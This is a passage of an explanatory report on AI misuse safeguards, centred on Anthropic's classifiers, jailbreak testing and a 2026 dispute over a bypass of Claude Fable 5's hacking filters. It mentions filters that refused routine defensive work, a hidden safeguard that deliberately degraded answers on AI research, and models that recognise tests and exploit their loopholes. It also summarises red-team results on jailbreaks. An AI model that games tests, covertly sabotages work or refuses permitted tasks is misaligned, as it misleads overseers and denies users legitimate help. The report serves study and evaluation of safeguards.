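Anthropic has published very little about how well the classifiers handle images. Some participants in the 2025 prototype test tried hiding requests in pictures of text, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how often this worked. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for images. A probe might recognise a dangerous request in a picture, because Claude's activations also reflect the images it receives, but one trained on written examples may work poorly on a photograph or a diagram.

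There is also little evidence about how well the classifiers work with agents. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions, and said it was unclear how well the classifiers would work in other settings. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when they tested the probe. The average input in a sample of Claude.ai traffic from the 2025 paper was nearly that long, at about 19,300 tokens, and an agent working for hours can process far more.

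The models themselves may be easier to misuse as agents. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more susceptible to harmful misuse in some tests that involved operating a computer. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. The tests measured only the models' behaviour, so they do not show whether the classifiers would have intervened. They suggest that preventing misuse depends more on the classifiers for agents than for chatbots, but neither paper on the classifiers reports how many harmful agent tasks they catch.

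## Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over its safeguards, 2026

The weapons classifiers block a narrow class of information. Anthropic built similar but broader classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. They were meant to cover most hacking and most of biology and chemistry, in long agent tasks as well as chats. Three days after the release, the US government issued an order over a reported bypass, and the order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic, officials and security experts then argued about how serious the bypass was.

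### One model, two levels of access

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In June it released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, but Anthropic lifted some of the filters for Mythos 5 users.

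Anthropic explained at launch that when a classifier flags a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Customers who reach Fable through the API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they set up a fallback. A weaker answer is usually less annoying than a refusal, so Anthropic could accept more false positives than if it had blocked requests.

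| Version | Who could use it | Filters lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | None |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Cybersecurity |
| Biology programme (planned at launch) | A small number of life-science researchers | Biology and chemistry |

Lifting filters one subject at a time limits the damage from a stolen account, since someone who took over a biologist's account would still face the hacking filters. But vetting is slow, and most organisations with software to protect had access only to Fable. Anthropic recommended using Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program for security work that Fable's filters block.

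Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test in which a model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so attacks on real users would fail more often, but an attacker would clearly still gain a great deal by getting past Fable's filters. The filters withhold only this extra ability, because someone they catch can still use Opus.

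### Tests before the release

Fable's hacking filter has the same two stages as Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers, a probe followed by a language model. Anthropic gave extra weight in training to long agent tasks, an area where it had previously published little evidence. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building an attack, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. But nobody was trying to evade the filter, and the model had time to do some work before the filter flagged the run.

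Several groups did try to evade the filters.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
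| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One Firefox attack and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success at making ransomware |

The 1,000 hours of testing in the public bounty were on Opus 4.8, not on Fable 5 as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported. Opus 4.8 was tested with the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. A probe depends on the activations of the model it was trained on, so the result applies only approximately to Fable. The private bounty did test Fable, but it was small. It found no jailbreak in 2,000 submissions, which, even if they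 were independent, is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. Participants in both bounties had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

The automated red-teamer could rewind and split a task into smaller pieces. Anthropic chose tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would indicate filtering or a refusal rather than a lack of skill. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. The drop from 57% to 5% is therefore good evidence that Fable's filters were much stronger than those on Opus 4.8, at least against this attacker. But Anthropic built both the attacker and the tasks, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes the same complaint about several of the card's strongest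 benchmark results.

Within hours, the UK institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still improving the attack when Fable launched. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

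Anthropic had expected the filters to withstand top experts for "several days of continuous attack", which roughly fits what happened. Its stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. This approach depends on investigators as well as filters, which is partly why Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule with this model.

### Four categories of request and the safety margin

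In July, Anthropic published a list of what the hacking filter should block. It divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
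| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their requests can look exactly like a criminal's, and the filter can't check whether they have permission. Anthropic classifies activities as prohibited if they help attackers far more than defenders, although it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them. The filter doesn't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking.

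The hardest line to apply is probably the one between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding. A request to look for flaws in a program is high-risk if only Fable could find them and low-risk if other models could too. A filter can't determine from the request what Fable will find. If it screens the answer instead, it needs a good estimate of what every other widely available model can do, which changes with each release.

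Anthropic deals with such uncertainty by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose Fable receives 100,000 requests related to security, 100 of them harmful. An ordinary threshold might block 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, while a stricter threshold might block 97 and 6,000. The stricter filter would therefore block about 700 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harm is a serious cyberattack and Opus answers the harmless requests instead, but not if the harmful requests are for information any search engine would provide.

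The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A person who gets slightly past the filter may get answers only to requests in the margin, which are mostly harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

### The 5% figure and the complaints

At launch, Anthropic said the new filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But in an open letter quoted by CyberScoop, dozens of security workers wrote that the oversensitive filters had become "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", as people reported that Fable would not do basic defensive tasks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes asking Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks and being moved to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits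 on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Both can be true, because the 5% is an average over all Fable users. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the filters interrupted every one of them, that would account for only two of the five percentage points, and other users might hardly notice the filters.

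The figure is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, so it includes sessions in which the filters correctly stopped an attacker. Many of the other flags were also not errors under Anthropic's rules, because the company had deliberately set the filters to catch penetration testing and most biology questions, regardless of who the user was. To calculate a false-positive rate, Anthropic would first have to decide whether blocking a legitimate penetration tester counts as a mistake.

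Counting sessions also does not show how much work the filters disrupted, because a session with one fallback counts the same as one in which Opus answered everything.

The system card reports that Fable refused 0.49% of harmless prompts in Anthropic's own app, the same rate as Opus 4.8. The prompts covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. The test measured how often the system declined to engage, so it may well not have counted harmless questions that Opus answered in Fable's place, and the rate is therefore little help in assessing the complaints.

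### The hidden limits on AI research

One of Fable's safeguards operated without notifying users. Anthropic worried that Fable would help other developers build powerful models without adequate safeguards. When a classifier detected work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and estimated there that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Goldman reported.

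The backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, the system card described a fallback to Opus, as with the other safeguards.

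Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because attackers who see a notice can keep rewording their request until the notice stops appearing. But a researcher whom the filter wrongly flagged would have had no way to know, and might have spent days looking for the fault in their own code. Secret limits also make it hard for outsiders to test a model, since a poor result could come from the model or from the safeguard. Although the safeguard affected only a small share of traffic, any researcher who got a bad answer could now suspect that the safeguard had caused it. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully repair trust.

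### From Amazon's report to the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior US officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

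Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials several times and argued that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull Fable and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

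At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

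Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and the order would have let Americans keep access if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from others. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it to protect software. According to Nolan, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, and European politicians cited it as a reason to depend less on American systems.

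Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and the company spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

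Amazon has said little in public. A spokesperson told Fortune that governments often ask for the company's views on security risks and that it does not share those discussions. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined its work on a severity scale, but neither step shows how serious Amazon thought the problem was in June.

The US government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the bypass, but the publication could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion with the company.

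Katie Moussouris, a software vulnerability specialist who is independent of Anthropic, read the research after the company chose to share it with her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. She thought the model had done what defenders need every day, fixing code and testing the fixes, and that removing this ability would make it worse at defence. The dozens of colleagues who signed the open letter had not read the research, but argued from experience with similar models that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at this work.

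The government had the better evidence on that last point. The model behind Fable, with its filters off, captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 stages in ExploitBench, compared with 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK institute also found that it outperformed GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 was then the strongest fully public model the institute had tested. But Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the bypass did not unlock those abilities, since even Haiku could produce the same result.

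Officials may instead have worried that a filter that fails on a borderline request could also fail on a dangerous one. That worry is reasonable, but there were grounds for it before Amazon reported anything. On launch day, Anthropic published the UK institute's progress towards a more serious jailbreak. If signs that the filters might eventually fail were enough to justify withdrawing Fable, that justification already existed at launch.

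The security writer Bruce Schneier was unimpressed with the safeguards, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is right about narrow jailbreaks, but Anthropic said that as of 30 June nobody had discovered a universal one. It also reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

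Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that this was connected to the dispute over Fable 5. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives, though he thinks export limits on advanced models may sometimes be justified. He called for a law with clear rules for testing and approving models.

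### What changed when Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and it does so more than 99% of the time. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable would resist new ones.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted, but did not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers who use open or foreign models don't face the same restrictions.

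For the behaviour that started the dispute, the new classifier probably makes little difference to attackers or to defenders with the same simple task. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had already shown that Opus could find the same flaws. Users lose more when the classifier wrongly interrupts difficult debugging, because Fable is much better at it than Opus.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report hacking jailbreaks in Fable, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures could prevent confusion like that in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was.

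### The draft severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many attack tasks rates CJS-4, while a prompt that yields an attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

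The level depends on four criteria. Anthropic illustrates the first with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw just before then. Suppose also that the technique worked only for this flaw, succeeded on the first try, and was known only to a researcher who reported it in confidence.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It would be high, because in Anthropic's example nothing else could find the flaw at the time.
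- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. It would be zero, because the technique works on a single vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack. It would be high if the model did nearly all the work, and lower if the attacker still had to write the exploit.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It would be zero while the researcher kept it confidential, and would rise to the maximum if someone posted it online.

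Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might well raise it here, because one of the listed reasons for doing so is a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software. If the same jailbreak appeared today, its capability gain would be zero, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring would then stop at CJS-0, even if the technique were public and easy to use.

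This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it gives the first criterion a lot of weight. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's bypass would probably also score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0. Anthropic proposed the scale while defending that same judgement. The government could accept all four criteria and still dispute the rating, for example by arguing that a model counts as "widely available" only if attackers can use it for the task. The baseline also rises as other models improve, so a jailbreak's rating can fall while the damage an attacker could do with it stays the same.

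Resilient Cyber welcomes a common scale but makes two other criticisms. One is that the criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Security teams had a similar problem with CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, which measures severity but not whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected computer does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

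The other criticism is that developers would own the scale used to rate their own models. This is a conflict of interest, because a developer has a reason to give jailbreaks of its models low scores. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The writer is a founding member of that project, so also has a stake in the outcome.

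Some such scale will be necessary as long as jailbreaks exist, and they will probably not go away. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, which is what matters when deciding whether to release a model.

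### Later versions and the November pause

Anthropic kept the two-form release for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, again describes as one model with two levels of safeguards. The company also narrowed Fable 5's biology filter after launch and says it now triggers on many fewer harmless requests. The filter still covers harmful and dual-use material, with a smaller safety margin.

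Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, an option that was still mostly a plan in June. This should help some of the defenders who complained, if Anthropic can vet them quickly and accurately.

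On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

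Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, and that the company's shares rose on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the pause to cost much, but neither fact shows why Anthropic acted.

The release pause reverses Anthropic's approach in June, when it launched Fable with deliberately broad filters and planned to refine them afterwards. The pause keeps new abilities from the general public while the work goes on, but it does not affect models already released, including Fable 5.2. It also remains difficult to judge what counts as an improvement. Anthropic can catch more attacks at any time by widening the safety margin, as it did in June and July, but this also interrupts more of defenders' legitimate work. Better filters would have to catch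 at least as many attacks while interrupting fewer legitimate users.

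## How outside observers judge whether past experience is enough for new models

Anthropic paused new releases in November 2026 based on its own view of its filters. Governments, academics and campaigners also judge whether safeguards are good enough for the next model, usually with much less information. They disagree about how useful the experience gained since 2020 is for a model that can do things no earlier model could.

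### The argument that experience carries over

OpenAI has long argued that public use reveals misuse that testers miss, such as the advertisements for dubious medicines that people wrote with GPT-3. Developers also keep tools they built while running earlier systems, such as classifiers, review procedures and collections of old attacks. Limited releases, like those of DALL·E 2 and Mythos Preview, let a company correct mistakes while few people can exploit them.

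Some recent results support this view. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests its models on jailbreaks that people found earlier and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, both of which would be hard to do without records of past misuse.

At an 8.5% failure rate, a persistent attacker who tried ten different techniques would have about a 59% chance that at least one worked, assuming the attempts were independent. But the 8.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's separate monitoring may catch some of the attempts that get past them.

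The UK government was also optimistic when its AI Security Institute published two years of test results in December 2025. It said "huge strides are being made" on safeguards, but acknowledged that the institute had found a way to bypass them in every system it tested.

### The argument that new capabilities change the problem

The opposing argument is that a new capability can change who attacks, what they stand to gain and how much harm one failure does, so safeguards that worked against earlier attackers may fail against new ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), complains there that companies have abandoned commitments to release new systems only with safety measures that match the systems' capabilities.

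The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives evidence that capable models increase the number of possible attackers. In one study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions (95% range, 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who used only the internet. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems, such as contamination in a dish, from photographs. Developers who had watched novices use GPT-3 for years would still know little about what novices might attempt with this kind of help.

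The cost of failure can matter more than the failure rate:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × harm per success.

Suppose a million people try to write scam messages, 5% get past the safeguards, and each success costs victims $100. The expected harm is $5 million. Now suppose only 1,000 people try to attack a power system, 0.1% get past much better safeguards, and each success costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, 200 times as much, even though the failure rate is 50 times lower. This invented example shows why a company's risk can grow even if it improves its safeguards every year.

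OpenAI does not assume that its old safeguards are enough. It says it significantly strengthened Astra's protections against harmful hacking, and that the model resists jailbreaks better over both short and long tasks. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK institute attacks companies' safeguards, is less confident that this will solve the problem. Davies said in a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that attackers had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, and that "we're a long way from cracking it".

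The institute still sees value in protecting the strongest systems. Doing so delays when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives everyone else time to prepare. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". The buffer may be short for hacking. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

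Limited releases help only if the company is willing to stop when it finds a problem. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both still paused some work later in 2026, but outsiders can no longer assume in advance that a company will pause.

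### What zero observed failures can show

Companies often report that testers made many attempts and none succeeded. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. A rate of 0.3% would still allow 30,000 successes in 10 million attempts, and a service with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly receive that many attempts.

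Testers would need about 30 million attempts without a success to bring the bound down to one expected success in 10 million attempts. The red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers made about 114 attempts an hour, and at that pace the testing would take around 263,000 hours. No company runs human testing on that scale, and any change to the model or its filters would weaken the result.

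Even this bound assumes that attackers' attempts resemble the testers', which is often false. If there are 10,000 ways to word a prohibited request and exactly one gets past the safeguards, a tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing it. The average success rate is 0.01%, well within the 0.3% bound. But if an attacker finds the wording that works and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed every time.

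Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. They can automate this learning. In February 2026, the UK institute described one technique for doing so, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The formula also counts slight variations of one prompt as independent attempts.

Good testers don't choose their attacks at random either. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence than the formula implies if the testers are as skilled and persistent as the likely attackers, and weaker evidence if they are less so. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study showing that how evaluators select attacks can make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

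### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK institute avoids some of these problems by measuring how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its testers pose as attackers and keep trying until they find one. They have succeeded with every system the institute has tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The times varied widely, as Davies and the institute's report show.

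| What the testers compared | Faster jailbreak | Slower jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The top row shows the roughly 40-fold improvement that encouraged the government. The testers used an attack that was already public on the older model, but had to invent their own for the newer one. The other rows show that companies have applied what they learned unevenly. One model's safeguards held against experts for hours on biology but failed within minutes on other subjects, partly because some monitoring systems cover only one kind of misuse.

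The institute also found that more capable models are not automatically harder to misuse. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, people attacked many models with various malicious requests. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted (an R² of 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in targeted defences. This supports the optimists' claim that work on safeguards is effective, but it also means that a new ability may have little protection until someone builds defences for it.

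Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Seven hours is less than a working day, but the institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also notes that getting a model to comply does not show that a novice could use the answer.

Like the testers of Anthropic's classifiers, those who tested OpenAI's biological safeguards had help that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI says it gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitor models. The company also switched off some enforcement during the tests, whereas an ordinary attacker might lose their account partway through.

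This access gives the institute better evidence than almost any other outsider has, but its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary. The *Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and does not name those whose safeguards it compares, so readers cannot use it to choose a safer product or check whether a particular company has improved.

### Images, sound, video and agents

For images and video, Bengio and colleagues found plenty of evidence of harm but very little about how common it is. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or roughly 350 people, said someone had made an intimate image of them without consent. Many victims of deepfakes and fraud never report them because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. The reviewers therefore rely heavily on databases of incidents, which can grow because abuse is spreading or because journalists are paying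 more attention.

Some of their evidence bears directly on whether experience carries over. Deepfake detection tools performed about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the older collections researchers normally use to test them. Viewers recognised AI-generated videos 10.7% of the time without warning labels, and still only 21.6% of the time with them.

The UK institute's safeguard results do not include separate figures for images or video. The institute's tests with laboratory photographs measured how much help a model could give, not whether safeguards would block that help. The Future of Life Institute praises Google DeepMind's watermarks but does not grade companies separately on images, sound or video.

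Sound has received even less outside testing. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combined video, sound and text seemed easier to spot than sound or text alone, so a phone call may be more dangerous than a video call. In February 2026, the UK institute announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs to study the risks of voice AI. In June it released a test, in speech as well as text, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Honest answers could help someone who suspects a fraud, but the test does not measure whether a voice generator would refuse to clone a relative's voice. The institute's framework for measuring AI assistance with fraud, also from February, covers only text-based models.

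Agents raise different concerns. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent can research a target, buy things and contact other people, and that people have less time to intervene because it acts independently. They also found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model may therefore be more willing to help with an attack in real use than its test results suggest.

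Agents can also complete much longer hacking tasks than before, measured by how long a human expert would take. The UK institute found that the length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months, and that growth then sped up. A filter that developers tested on one-hour tasks may soon have to handle much longer ones. The institute also found that agents could do more when it gave them more computing power, so a test that allows little computing power may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

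Apart from its short test of Fable 5, most of the institute's 2026 publications on agents cover what agents can do or what they do without permission. The companies themselves still do most of the testing of how often safeguards stop people from deliberately misusing agents.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, assesses companies rather than attacking their models. For its July 2026 index, it collected public documents, benchmark results and answers to a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The table, taken from the institute's summary, shows the overall grades and the grades in the two areas most relevant to misuse.

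| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

xAI's F for handling current harms is unsurprising after Grok's image editing in January, but the category covers more than misuse. Reviewers also treated military contracts as a growing source of current harm and criticised Anthropic over them. A grade also cannot show what share of attacks a company stops. Anthropic could have received its B− for excellent filters and some other failing, or for mediocre filters and good conduct elsewhere.

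Each expert could weight the evidence differently, and the institute published only the averages. An average of C could mean that all seven agreed or that some gave much higher grades than others. The experts also depended on what companies had disclosed. Researchers at Simula have compared the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to see how much an outsider could verify.

The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it does not cover the dispute over that model's safeguards or the later pauses. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that responsible AI practices are growing but not keeping pace with deployment.

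### Safety cases

A company could make its reasoning easier to check by writing a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK institute began planning research on safety cases for AI in August 2024, and in May 2025 published an example for safeguards against misuse.

Suppose a company wants to show that the public can use its chatbot without a serious risk that novices will make biological weapons. It might make four claims, and a reviewer would look for ways each could be false.

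| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards cover every way of using the model | An audit of live traffic | A platform runs without them, as Anthropic's contractor sites did for eleven months |
| Getting past them takes an expert many hours | Outside red-teaming | Someone posts a working jailbreak |
| The company usually notices the attempt before it succeeds | Detection times in past cases | The attacker spreads the attempts across stolen accounts |
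| A novice would need the model's help for weeks | Studies of novices using the model | A new model gives more useful answers or carries out more of the work |

The argument fails if any of the claims is false. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. Writing the claims down also shows where past experience helps. Six years of detecting abusive accounts is useful evidence for the third claim but weak evidence for the fourth, which the company has to test again for each new model.

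A company can use a simpler argument while its model is weak. In November 2024, the UK institute published a template for arguing that a system is unable to carry out serious hacking. This argument doesn't require any safeguards, but it no longer holds when the model improves.

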